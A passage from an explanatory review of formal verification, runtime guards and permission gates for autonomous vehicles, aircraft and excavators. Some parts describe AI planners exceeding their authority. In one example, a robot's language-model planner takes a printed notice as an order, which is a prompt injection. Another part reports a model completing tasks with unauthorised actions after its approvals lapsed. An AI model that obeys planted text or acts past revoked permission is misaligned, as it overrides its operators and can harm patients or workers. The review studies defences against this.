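Rules that involve distances were harder to check. To verify that the aircraft never comes within 500 feet of another, Webster and colleagues had to add positions and speeds to the model. They considered one situation, an aircraft approaching head-on, and varied the sensor's range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. The rule held at every range. But at the longest range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and only 820 feet in a detailed flight simulator, partly because the modelled aircraft turned instantly.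 With a realistic rate of turn, the rule still held, but the model's closest approach fell to 929 feet, which was still 109 feet more than the simulator's.

### Joining and leaving a platoon

In a platoon of road vehicles, a human drives the lead vehicle and software controls the speed and steering of those that follow. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) verifies the software that decides when a vehicle may join or leave. This decision is largely a question of authority, because the leader's agreement gives the vehicle permission.

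To join in the middle of a platoon, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells the vehicle behind the requested place to open a gap of about 17 metres, waits for confirmation and then sends its agreement. The joining driver changes lane by hand. The software takes over the speed once the vehicle is in the right lane, and the steering once it is less than 20 metres from the vehicle ahead. One of the requirements on the agent was:

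G ( goal(join) ∧ ¬B(agreement) ) → G ¬do(change lane)

One requirement is that if a vehicle wants to join the platoon but never believes the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane. AJPF took around 12 hours to check a single agent against such requirements, with simple stand-ins for its vehicle and for messages from the others. Checking a whole platoon this way was infeasible, and AJPF could not handle time limits.

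Kamali and colleagues therefore used a second model checker, Uppaal, which works on simplified diagrams of a system's states with clocks attached. For a leader and three followers, Uppaal verified in less than three seconds that the leader's agreement always comes after the gap has opened. It also verified that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds and leaving takes between 30 and 50.

They then proved that the results can be combined. AJPF had checked the agent's code against inputs at least as varied as those in the real system, so its results carry over to the full system. Uppaal had checked the timing with a simplified agent, which is enough if the simplification does not change the timing. Together the proofs show that no vehicle starts to join until there is space for it. The weak point is the timed model. Kamali and colleagues built it by hand, so its match with the code depended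 partly on their care. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added reasoning about space. A vehicle first claims part of a lane, then turns the claim into a reservation once it has decided the move is safe.

The rules for returning control to the driver show how much depends on which requirement is verified. A vehicle must get the leader's permission to leave, except in an emergency, and must keep automatic control until it has opened enough space. The 2016 study verified that the agent never switches off automatic speed control without the leader's agreement, with no exception for emergencies. If the leader's radio fails, a program that satisfies this requirement will not return speed control to the driver, however urgently the driver wants it.

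Kamali and colleagues planned one procedure to keep the platoon safe through a recoverable communication delay and another to dissolve it if the delay was unrecoverable. They left both out of the verified code because adding them made the program too large for AJPF to verify any property. The proofs therefore cover the orderly exchange of permission but not communication failures, when a driver would most need to take over.

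### Proofs about motion

Belief-desire-intention agents leave physical motion to other software. André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University has developed a method for proving properties of decisions and motion together. The method describes a machine as a hybrid system, which combines discrete steps, such as applying the brakes, with continuous change, such as slowing down. The calculation of the quarry truck's stopping time is an informal argument of this kind.

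The group's best-known industrial case is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot a vertical instruction, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues counted two aircraft as colliding if they came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

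The first step was to work out a safe region for each instruction, which is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a collision. Suppose an aircraft in level flight is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, while another approaches head-on at the same height. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second every second. At the minimum acceleration, the aircraft reaches its climbing speed after 3.1 seconds, having risen 39 feet, and takes another 2.4 seconds to reach 100 feet above its starting height. If the two are closing at 1,000 feet per second and must stay 500 feet apart horizontally until then, they must start at least 500 + 5,500 = 6,000 feet apart. A pilot who takes five seconds to react needs at least 5,000 feet more.

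Jeannin and colleagues then proved that instructions chosen from the safe regions prevent collisions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the proof, gives the theorem in a compact form, here with the safe-region condition shortened to L:

(init ∧ L) → [ ( (advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion )* ] nocol

The left side requires basic facts about the encounter (init) and a start inside the safe region (L). The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". In each round, the system either issues a new instruction that passes the test L or keeps the old one (skip). The pilot chooses any acceleration that complies with the instruction, and the aircraft move according to their equations of motion. The star allows any number of rounds, and "nocol" means no collision. Since the symbols stand for any speeds and distances, one proof covers infinitely many encounters. The proof took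 hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which automates the geometric part.

The real ACAS X looks up its instructions in a table rather than calculating safe regions. The table was produced by an optimisation program that balances the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. Jeannin and colleagues therefore compared the table with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 of its points. With a three-second delay before the pilot responded, the table's instruction was unsafe at 2.3 per cent of points, about 15 billion, although a provably safe alternative existed. The other 97.7 per cent include points where no available instruction was provably safe.

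In one counterexample, the other aircraft is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the other is descending at the same rate. If both continue, the pilot's aircraft climbs above the other well before they meet, and they pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table's instruction is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off and the other descends onto it about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the designers began to improve.

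Many of the 15 billion cases were less serious, because ACAS X could have corrected its instruction later. When Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) allowed for such corrections in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on how they assumed the pilot would react. They describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification, because ACAS X also interpolates between the table's points. They add that the ACAS X team found one of the flaws independently by simulation, so finding that flaw did not require the proof.

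The original theorem also assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) partly removes this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently.

### Confining software to its permissions

A proof about the decision-making program gives little assurance about the autonomous system's behavior if other software on the same computer can send commands in the program's place. The kernel, the core of an operating system, is supposed to prevent this, and the seL4 kernel has a formal proof that it does.

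The seL4 kernel enforces bounded authority for software components by letting programs reach memory, devices and each other only through capabilities. A capability is a record that names an object and the rights its holder has over it, such as permission to read a block of memory. The kernel keeps these records where programs cannot alter them. When a program requests an operation, the kernel refuses unless the program holds a capability that allows it. A camera program with no capability for the link to the flight computer cannot send anything over that link, even if an attacker has rewritten the entire program.

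*Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a presentation on seL4, lists linked proofs that the kernel's design enforces isolation, that its source code behaves only as the design specifies, and that the machine code preserves the meaning of the source code. It also lists three gaps at the time: nobody had verified the kernel's start-up, the model of the memory hardware was abstract, and the proofs did not rule out leaks through the timing of operations.

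DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested this kind of design in a programme called HACMS. One of its vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Kathleen Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes how one computer controlled the flight, and a second, the mission computer, directed it and communicated with the ground. The mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions. One held all the security-critical code, including the code for talking to the ground station and the flight computer. The other held the camera software, running on ordinary Linux, and the attackers, called the Red Team, installed their own code there.

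In February 2017, rogue camera software and a virus introduced through a USB stick during maintenance attacked the helicopter on a routine mission near Mesa, Arizona. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, and according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the safety pilot did not touch the controls. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack a small drone from the same programme. Gernot Heiser (2021), a leader of the seL4 project, reported that they failed. Industrial use has continued, and Collins Aerospace (2025) reported an initial integration of seL4 with its software for autonomous missions.

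The helicopter exercise is good evidence that confinement can work on a real aircraft, since the Red Team started with its own code on the mission computer. But it provides no evidence about the decisions made in the trusted partition. The kernel would have passed on a bad command from the mission software just as it would a good one, because that software had permission to send it.

### Decisions that come from training

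The main objection to the first view is that much decision-making is now learned through training. A neural network has no plans for a model checker to step through and no stored reasons to inspect.

Engineers can still prove some things about a network. They specify a range of inputs and a condition on the output, and a tool tries to prove that every input in the range produces an output that meets it. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* describes an experiment on a tiny network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output. The method divided the possible encounters into 23.2 million small regions, of which 185,000 were critical for safety. The tool verified the network as safe in only 21,400 of these, about 12 per cent. The method deliberately overestimates what could happen, so a region that fails may not contain a real collision.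 Results on such a small network also don't show the limits of current tools.

A network that acts repeatedly is harder to verify because each output changes the next input. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, described verifying such control systems as a substantial challenge and proposed a test problem. It is based on networks that compress the lookup table of a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had mostly checked these networks one decision at a time.

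Writing the specification is a more basic difficulty, and better tools would not remove it. It is possible for a collision-avoidance network, because the inputs are distances and speeds, but not for a network that recognises people in images. A tool may be able to prove that small changes to a particular image will not alter the network's answer, but that answer could already be wrong.

People who hold this view reply that learned components should be kept away from the most important decisions. In Dennis's design, image classifiers and motion planners supply information and carry out commands, while an explicit agent makes the key high-level choices. In the quarry, a network could recognise people and plan a smooth path, while a short verified program would decide whether the grant is valid, how to respond to a stop command and who may release the truck afterwards.

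This reply is convincing for the three governance properties, because their rules are short and people will want to write them down anyway. However, it does not ensure that the network's information is true, and it works only if the designers can keep the important choices in the explicit layer. They cannot fully do so if a language model has to turn an order such as "clear the north face before the rain" into a grant. If a learned planner chooses every manoeuvre, the explicit program can only allow or refuse what the planner proposes, so the proof covers something much closer to a guard or a permission gate than a decision-maker.

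## Second view: verify a small guard that can override the machine's motion

Engineers who hold the second view accept that they may never prove much about a learned planner, so they leave it unverified and rely on a small, verified guard that can override it. If the guard always takes over in time and then acts safely, the machine stays safe whatever the planner does.

The quarry truck's guard may be a page of code, short enough for a theorem prover to verify completely. The proof holds whatever commands the planner sends, so the maker can retrain the planner every month without repeating the proof. An attacker who rewrites the planner but cannot alter the guard also gains little.

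The design also suits interruptibility. A dispatcher's stop command can go straight to the guard, which brakes without the planner's cooperation, much as Bengio and colleagues recommend for software agents. The design helps less with bounded authority, because a guard that checks only distances and speeds will let a truck drive safely on a road it wasn't assigned. Checking permission takes a different component.

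### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article. Sha and his colleagues had earlier used it for upgrades, letting engineers try new control software on a running machine because trusted software could take over. *S3A* (2012), which adapts the design to resist malware, gives its guiding idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

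A Simplex system has an unproved complex controller, a verified safety controller and a verified decision module that switches between them. In the quarry truck, the planner is the complex controller. The safety controller might do nothing except brake fully while holding the current lane. Several times a second, the truck goes through the following cycle:

1. The sensors send their readings to both controllers.
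2. The planner proposes a command for the engine, brakes and steering, and the safety controller computes its own.
3. The decision module works out whether the safety controller could still keep the truck safe if the planner's command ran until the next check.
4. If so, the planner's command goes to the motors. If not, the safety controller's command goes instead.

Once the truck is well clear of danger, the decision module can return control to the planner. After a dispatcher's stop command, the module must wait for an authorised resume command.

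Engineers have used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics, according to *S3A*. In one variant, the safety controller and decision module run on a separate chip, so a crash or infection on the main processor cannot disable them.

### When the guard must take over

The hard part of the design is the switching rule. Suppose the truck is *D* metres from a boundary it must not cross, such as the entrance to a closed road, and is heading towards it. The earlier figures for speed (*v* = 10), braking (*b* = 2) and the interval between checks (*p* = 0.1) still apply, but the guard is on board, so there is no link delay.

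If the guard lets the planner continue, it cannot intervene until the next check, and by then the truck has travelled *vp* metres. Braking takes another *v*²/(2*b*) metres. The guard may therefore leave the planner in control only if the distance to the boundary exceeds the reaction distance plus the braking distance:

*D* > *vp* + *v*²/(2*b*) = 1 + 25 = 26 metres.

The check needs the small first term. If it compared *D* with the braking distance alone, a truck 25.2 metres from the boundary would pass. A tenth of a second later, the truck would be 24.2 metres away but still need 25 metres to stop, so it would overrun the boundary by 80 centimetres.

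The formula also assumes that the truck does not speed up between checks, which is too generous to an untrusted planner. If the engine can add at most *a* = 1 metre per second every second, the condition becomes:

*D* > *vp* + *ap*²/2 + (*v* + *ap*)²/(2*b*) ≈ 26.5 metres.

The proof that this rule works follows the usual theorem-proving pattern. It shows that one property is always preserved, namely that the truck has at least its braking distance left. If the condition holds at one check, the property still holds at the next, even if the planner uses full throttle in between. If the condition fails, the guard brakes, and the remaining distance then shrinks no faster than the braking distance. So a truck that starts with enough room never crosses the boundary. The proof holds however the planner works, but it relies on the brakes. On the wet slope, the guard would have to intervene at about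 52 metres.

### Carrying a proof over to the running machine

Something has to detect when the brakes no longer behave as the model assumes. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving the necessary checks from the verified model.

Mitsch and Platzer's running example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds at most *m* litres and currently holds *x*. A controller sets the net flow *f*, which is positive when the tank is filling, and it runs at least once every ε seconds. They prove that the tank never overflows if the controller always chooses a flow between −1 and (*m* − *x*)/ε litres per second. If the tank has 0.6 litres of room left and ε is one second, for example, it may fill at no more than 0.6 litres per second. Like the truck's switching condition, this limit leaves enough room for whatever happens before the next check.

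The safety proof establishes that every run of the model is safe. To get a monitor, Mitsch and Platzer put a different question about the same model to the theorem prover: is there a run that leads from the previous readings to the current ones? The prover cannot answer this in advance, because it depends on the readings. But it can simplify the question step by step, removing the loop and solving the equations of motion, until only arithmetic is left. That arithmetic is the monitor. For the tank it comes to the following, where a plus sign marks a current reading and *t*⁺ is the time since the controller last ran:

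−1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε, *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺, 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε, *x* ≥ 0, *x*⁺ ≥ 0

In words, the controller chose a permitted flow, the water level changed as that flow predicts, the controller ran on time, and the level was never below empty. The difficult reasoning all takes place before release, so on the running machine the monitor only has to insert numbers and compare them.

ModelPlex makes three such checks at each step. Before a command reaches the valves, a controller monitor tests whether the model permits it. A prediction monitor tests whether a disturbance of up to a stated size could make the tank unsafe before the next check. Afterwards, a model monitor compares what happened with what the model allows.

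Under the theorem that connects the proof to the real tank, the current state is safe if the model is proved safe, the first state meets the model's starting conditions, and every pair of successive states passes the model monitor. Each passed check means that the model could have taken that step, so the steps together form a run of the model, and every run of the model is safe. This proof depends on readings from the real tank, so it cannot be finished in advance and covers only the run in progress.

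How serious a failed check is depends on which monitor reports it. If the controller monitor rejects a command, the guard can substitute one that the safety proof covers before the rejected command reaches the valves. A mismatch from the model monitor is more serious because the real system has already departed from the model, so the proof no longer applies to the rest of the run. The current state is still safe if the prediction monitor passed at the previous step. But the proof of the fallback relied on the same model, so Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee the fallback only if the real system stays within a known distance of the model. Beyond that distance, the fallback is a best effort, as when a truck with weak brakes can only keep using them.

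Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates a mismatch between model and reality with a modeled ball that loses no speed when it bounces. He proves the model safe and derives correct monitors from it, but every real ball violates them. ModelPlex monitors also use exact real numbers, which processors cannot handle quickly. Platzer describes a tool, VeriPhy, that solves this problem by converting the monitors to machine code through a chain of proofs.

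### Guards for learned controllers

Such a guard around a learned controller is often called a shield. It blocks the controller's unsafe actions before they are carried out. The simplest method is to train the controller without the shield and add the shield when the real machine is used. Platzer points out that the controller may then perform poorly, because it meets vetoes that it never experienced in training. Fulton and Platzer instead kept the shield in place during reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and found that the program learned considerably faster. Each veto identified a bad action immediately, whereas without the shield the program would have had to learn from a crash which earlier action had caused it. However, a controller trained with a shield may come to depend on it, and learns nothing about situations outside the shield's limits.

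Aviation has a standard for such designs, F3269, which the standards body ASTM International first issued for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended to aircraft in general in 2021. It describes how to limit the behaviour of an aircraft containing a complex function by pairing that function with a monitor and recovery functions. This gives manufacturers a recognised way to justify a component they cannot fully verify, although they must still show that their own guard works. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) find in *GURU* that guidance in aviation, space and the nuclear industry is converging on independent checks of learned components. Their company builds systems of this type, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They acknowledge that the guidance ranges from research papers to a proposed rule and is not a single certification regime.

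Researchers also want to use guards with the large pre-trained models that now interpret scenes and suggest plans for robots and vehicles. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a research agenda that uses a Simplex architecture as its run-time layer. Verification before release would supply the monitors and the limits they enforce, and testing would help set the thresholds for switching. The agenda treats Simplex as settled and places most open problems elsewhere, such as in writing specifications and checking that the model's description of a scene matches reality.

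### The ground-collision guard on the F-16

The best-known guard in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and American F-16s have carried it since 2014.

Auto GCAS applies a switching condition in three dimensions. It predicts the aircraft's path from satellite positioning and other flight data, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manoeuvre starts at the last instant that still prevents an impact. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn, after which his F-16 fell from over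 three miles to under 4,400 feet. He was less than four seconds from the ground when the system recovered the aircraft.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli arm repeated the higher figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Both pilot counts exceed the 10 lives that, according to Shapiro, the US Air Force expected the system to save over the F-16 fleet's remaining service. The US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

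This is strong evidence that a simple guard can take over from a failing controller in time, although here that controller is a person. It is weaker evidence for formal verification, because Shapiro argues for the system's reliability from flight tests, which recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures over 103 flights.

Shapiro lists the designers' requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Because preventing collisions comes last, the designers accepted that the system might fail to prevent some crashes in order to leave pilots free to fly low and fight. The pilot can also override the system, which helps when the pilot knows that the stored map is wrong but also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a recovery that would have saved the aircraft. According to a profile by the Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US federal employees,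 pilots at first resisted the system because they did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts. Many changed their minds when it saved a life within weeks of installation.

The quarry truck needs a similar decision about who can override the guard. The planner must not be able to override it, or the proof is worthless. If a person can, that power, like any other authority, needs a grant with limits and a record of each use.

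### Shared sensors

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study dependable computing, object that a guard fed by the same sensors as the controller shares the controller's errors. This arrangement is usual. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes Simplex as sending the same sensor data to both controllers. Suppose the truck's positioning system puts it 15 metres farther from the closed road than it is. The planner drives on, and the guard brakes 15 metres too late. Or suppose a neural network fails to detect a person in a cloud of dust. A guard that relies on the network's list of people will not brake for that person. Putting the guard on its own chip does not help, because the fault is in the data.

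One reply is to give the guard its own sensors, preferably of a different type. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main worry about simultaneous failures is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to build the copies differently. But different types of sensor can still fail together. For example, thick dust may degrade both a camera and a laser scanner.

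Engineers can also design the switching rule to allow for measurement errors. If the measured position is never wrong by more than 3 metres, the guard can subtract 3 metres from the measured distance and intervene at 29.5 metres instead of 26.5. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), also by Mitsch and Platzer, extends ModelPlex to systems that can observe only part of their own state. A margin like this covers errors of a known maximum size, but not a person whom the sensors miss entirely.

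Auto GCAS largely avoids the problem because it relies on the aircraft's position and a map of the ground, so it does not have to recognise objects. The objection is therefore much weaker for fixed boundaries than for people and other vehicles. That is fairly good news for governance properties, since many limits on a truck's authority concern places and speeds. Someone would still have to keep the map current as the quarry changes.

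Where recognition is unavoidable, Zheng and colleagues want the sensing software to report "unknown" instead of a doubtful answer. The guard can then treat anything unknown as an obstacle. This is safer, but the truck will sometimes brake unnecessarily, for example for a patch of dust.

### Needless interventions

A guard has to allow for the worst case, so it will often intervene when nothing is wrong. If the quarry sets the truck's guard for wet ground all year, the truck will brake 52 metres from a boundary on dry days, when 26.5 metres would be enough. Mitsch and Platzer report the same problem with ModelPlex. Real clocks drift and real sensors are slightly inaccurate, so a monitor derived from an idealised model is safe but tends to trigger the fallback rather often.

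They recommend building the expected inaccuracies into the model, so that only unexpected deviations trigger the fallback. The safety proof must then cover a wider range of behaviour, which can require stricter limits on the controller.

Another remedy is to calculate more while the machine is running. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* describes a guard for autonomous vehicles that predicts every position its own vehicle could reach in the near future. It switches to the safety controller only if those positions overlap with an obstacle or with the positions another vehicle could reach. Small on-board processors may not have enough computing time for these predictions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a compromise called proofs on demand, in which the guard runs a quick check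 that looks one step ahead and does the longer calculation only when that check fails. If the rule comes from an overly strict certificate, the quick check alone would stop the machine unnecessarily.

Needless interventions also make people less willing to keep a guard in use, as the F-16 pilots' early resistance suggests. A quarry manager whose trucks keep stopping for no visible reason will probably look for a way to switch the guard off.

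### When no safe fallback exists

The switching rule protects a truck that starts with enough room to stop. A truck moving at 10 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop, so if someone steps out from behind an excavator 20 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent a collision. The guard's proof does not cover this case because it assumes the truck has enough room to stop at the start.

Supporters of guards reply that the truck should not have been going so fast where it could not see. The guard can treat the edge of the sensors' view as the boundary, as if a person might be standing just beyond it. With 20 metres of clear view on dry ground, the switching condition then holds the truck to about 31 kilometres an hour. If people may walk towards the truck, the speed limit has to be lower. This protects people, but it slows the quarry's trucks at every blind corner, whether or not anyone is there.

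For some machines, it is hard to design a fallback that engineers can verify. When several aircraft fly close together, for example, one aircraft's escape route may cross another's. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two approaches. In the first, engineers put heavy effort into verifying the safety controller, the monitor and the switching logic before release. In the second, they assume nothing about the safety controller and check its plans while the machine is running.

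*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) develops the second approach and proves that it is safe. The guard always keeps one escape plan that it has already checked. When the complex controller proposes a command, the backup controller proposes a sequence of commands to follow it. If the guard can confirm that the whole sequence is safe, it allows the command and stores the sequence as the new escape plan. Otherwise it follows the old plan. Because a bad proposal never replaces a good plan, the backup controller can be an unverified neural network. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

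This removes the need to prove the fallback correct in advance, but the machine must still start with a safe plan, and the guard must be able to predict what the other vehicles will do. The plan must also end in a state where the machine can safely remain, and a truck stopped on a busy haul road may not be safe for long.

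## The second view applied to permissions: checking authority when the machine acts

A guard does not check permission, so engineers who hold the second view can add a permission gate, another small component that does. The planner can again stay unverified.

In an example from *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), an operator sends a hospital robot from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 with a package of medicine. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The language model that plans the route treats the notice as a new order. The way to Station 103 is clear and the robot keeps to its speed limit, so a safety check approves every movement, and the medicine arrives at a station the operator never chose. Even if the notice is genuine, it does not authorize the change, because only someone with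 authority over the delivery may redirect it.

Permission can also lapse between approval and action. Suppose the dispatcher approves a load for the north tip at 14:00, and the foreman closes the tip at 14:02 because people are working below it. If the truck checked its permission only at 14:00, it will dump its load at 14:05 under an approval that was genuine but has lapsed.

Both faults occur in released software. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about AI agent products in which an approval did not match what the software then did. In five cases, the software relied on an approval after the facts behind it had changed, for example when someone rewrote a script after a user had approved it. In the other twelve, the facts had not changed, but the approval had never covered the action. Thirteen of the advisories concern a single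 product, so they are weak evidence of how common such faults are.

A more capable planner does not solve the problem, because it may not know that its permission is no longer valid. Santos-Grueiro gave language models tasks in which an approval, or a condition behind it, changed partway through. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 25 of 36 tasks with an unauthorised action. When the system sent a notice, the number fell to one. But a notice helps only if it arrives before the model issues its last command.

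### What a permission gate needs

Like Schneider's monitors, a permission gate must check every relevant action and resist tampering. Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) says it should also be small and well specified enough to analyse.

The truck's gate can check every action only if commands have no other route to the motors. If a maintenance laptop can also send drive commands, a proof about the gate does not cover them. The gate must also check each action afresh, because the facts behind the last decision may have changed. To resist tampering, it needs its own protected memory, clock and list of grants, which the planner cannot alter. A kernel such as seL4 could provide that separation. As with a guard, a proof is feasible if the gate is kept small, which also favours simple rules about roads, speeds and times.

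*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no request can reach a robot's motors without passing through a gate that checks it. The proof is short because it assumes that the gate is the only channel to the motors. On a real truck, someone would have to check the wiring and software to confirm this. In simulation, the gate intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. The missed actions don't contradict the proof, which shows that every request is checked, not that the checks always give the right answer.

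Qin and colleagues also tested violations that begin after the gate has let an action through. Methods that checked only beforehand detected none of these, as expected, because their checks had finished before the violations began. Continued monitoring detected 61.3 per cent, but this figure mostly reflects the simulation's settings, which gave the detectors an average chance of about 60 per cent of detecting a violation at each check.

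*NavGPT-3* (2026) describes a simple way to cancel commands that are already waiting. The system keeps a version number that goes up whenever someone revokes or replaces a permission, and each command carries the number that was current when the planner issued it. A command is eligible only if

the operation holds permission to move, **and** version(command) = current version, **and** the command's preconditions hold.

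Suppose the current version is 7 when the dispatcher revokes the truck's permission. The version becomes 8, and every command issued under version 7 becomes ineligible, wherever it is waiting. If no command is eligible, the robot stops. An eligible command that passes this permission gate must then pass the guard, a collision filter.

### An excavator that checks permission as it moves

*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, October 2026) describes the most detailed test on heavy machinery, a simulation of a 30-tonne excavator that takes its orders through a language model. The model proposes an action, such as dumping a load at a certain site, and a trusted program turns this into an exact motion of the swing, boom, arm and bucket. Dumping begins about 11 seconds after the motion starts, so someone has plenty of time to close the site before then.

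The operator first issues a mission contract, which has a version number and lists the permitted destinations, skills and limits. The operator also issues a capability, a record of rights like the capabilities in seL4. It expires at a set time, and the operator can revoke it sooner.

When the gateway approves an action, it issues a lease that is good for one use:

*L* = MAC( *n*, *r*, H(action), H(motion), H(state), H(contract), *C*, tolerance, *t*₀, *t*ₑ )

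H stands for a hash, a short value computed from the data that in practice changes whenever the data change. MAC stands for a message authentication code, which only a holder of the gateway's secret key can produce. The lease also contains a number that is never reused (*n*), the identity of the request (*r*), the capability (*C*), and the times of issue and expiry.

The lease therefore approves one motion under one version of the contract. If someone substitutes a different motion, the fingerprints no longer match, even if the contract would have allowed that motion.

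The excavator may wait before it moves, so the gateway checks again at dispatch:

1. It verifies the seal and the expiry time, and confirms that the lease is unused.
2. It compares the action, the motion, the recorded starting state and the current contract with the fingerprints in the lease.
3. It checks again that the current contract and capability allow the action.
4. It measures the joints and confirms that they have not drifted beyond the tolerance.
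5. It marks the lease as used, logs the event and releases the motion.

Locks prevent anyone from changing the contract or revoking the capability while these steps run. Without the locks, the operator could close the site just after step 3, and the gateway would still release the motion at step 5.

The tolerance is necessary because a waiting excavator never stays perfectly still. The tolerance ranged from 5.5 to 6.6 degrees, depending on the motion. In the tests with a full bucket, the joints drifted by less than 0.2 degrees before dispatch, but they drifted every time, so a gateway that required an exact match would have rejected all 52 of these dispatches.

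Once the excavator is moving, a supervisor checks every 10 milliseconds whether the capability is still valid, the contract is unchanged and the joints are following the approved motion. If any check fails, it withdraws permission and requests a stop. The excavator needs a new lease before it can resume.

### When the stop arrives

Heydari Shahna and colleagues prove a proposition about this design. Every motion that the gateway releases matches its approval under the current contract and a valid capability, and no lease releases more than one motion. If the system records a loss of authority at time *t*ᵣ, the supervisor detects it by

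*t*ᵣ + 0.01 seconds,

and a stop is in place by

*t*ᵣ + 0.01 + *δ* seconds,

where *δ* is an upper limit on the time needed to compute and install the stop.

The proof is a short argument on paper. It assumes that nobody can forge the seals, that the clocks and sensors are right, and that the gateway is the only way to command the machine. The time starts when the system records the revocation, so it does not include any radio delay after the operator presses the button.

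The second deadline also depends on the computer finding an acceptable stop. It tries stopping times from half a second to eight seconds and takes the first that passes its checks. It found one in every test, but the proposition does not show that it always will. The deadline covers only installing the stop, so a full interruptibility requirement would have to add the time the machine takes to come to rest, which was up to 2.1 seconds when the excavator was swinging a load.

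### What the tests found

The first tests involved commands only, with 552 attack cases and 120 legitimate ones. The gateway released no unauthorised motion and admitted every legitimate case, typically in half a millisecond. However, 48 of the attack cases could not have produced an unauthorised dispatch under any gateway, so the attack result slightly overstates the gateway's performance.

For comparison, Heydari Shahna and colleagues ran a version that made its full checks only at approval. At dispatch, it checked only that the lease was genuine, unexpired and unused. This version released 120 unauthorised motions, all after something had changed since approval, such as a revocation or a substituted target. Both versions made the same full checks at approval, so this is good evidence for checking again at the time of action.

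The next tests used a simulated excavator with a full bucket. When the operator closed the site between approval and dispatch, the version that relied on the earlier check dumped its whole load there. The full system held the load until the operator reopened the site, and then dumped it under a new lease.

In the hardest tests, the operator closed the site while the excavator was already moving:

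| Response to the closure | Most soil dumped in the closed site | Time to settle after a stop while swinging | Swing back after that stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on (no supervision after dispatch) | 1.23 m³ | – | – |
| Freeze in place | 0.24 m³ | 6.3 s | 24.9° |
| Planned stop, with the bucket curled back | 0.33 m³ | 2.1 s | 0.05° |

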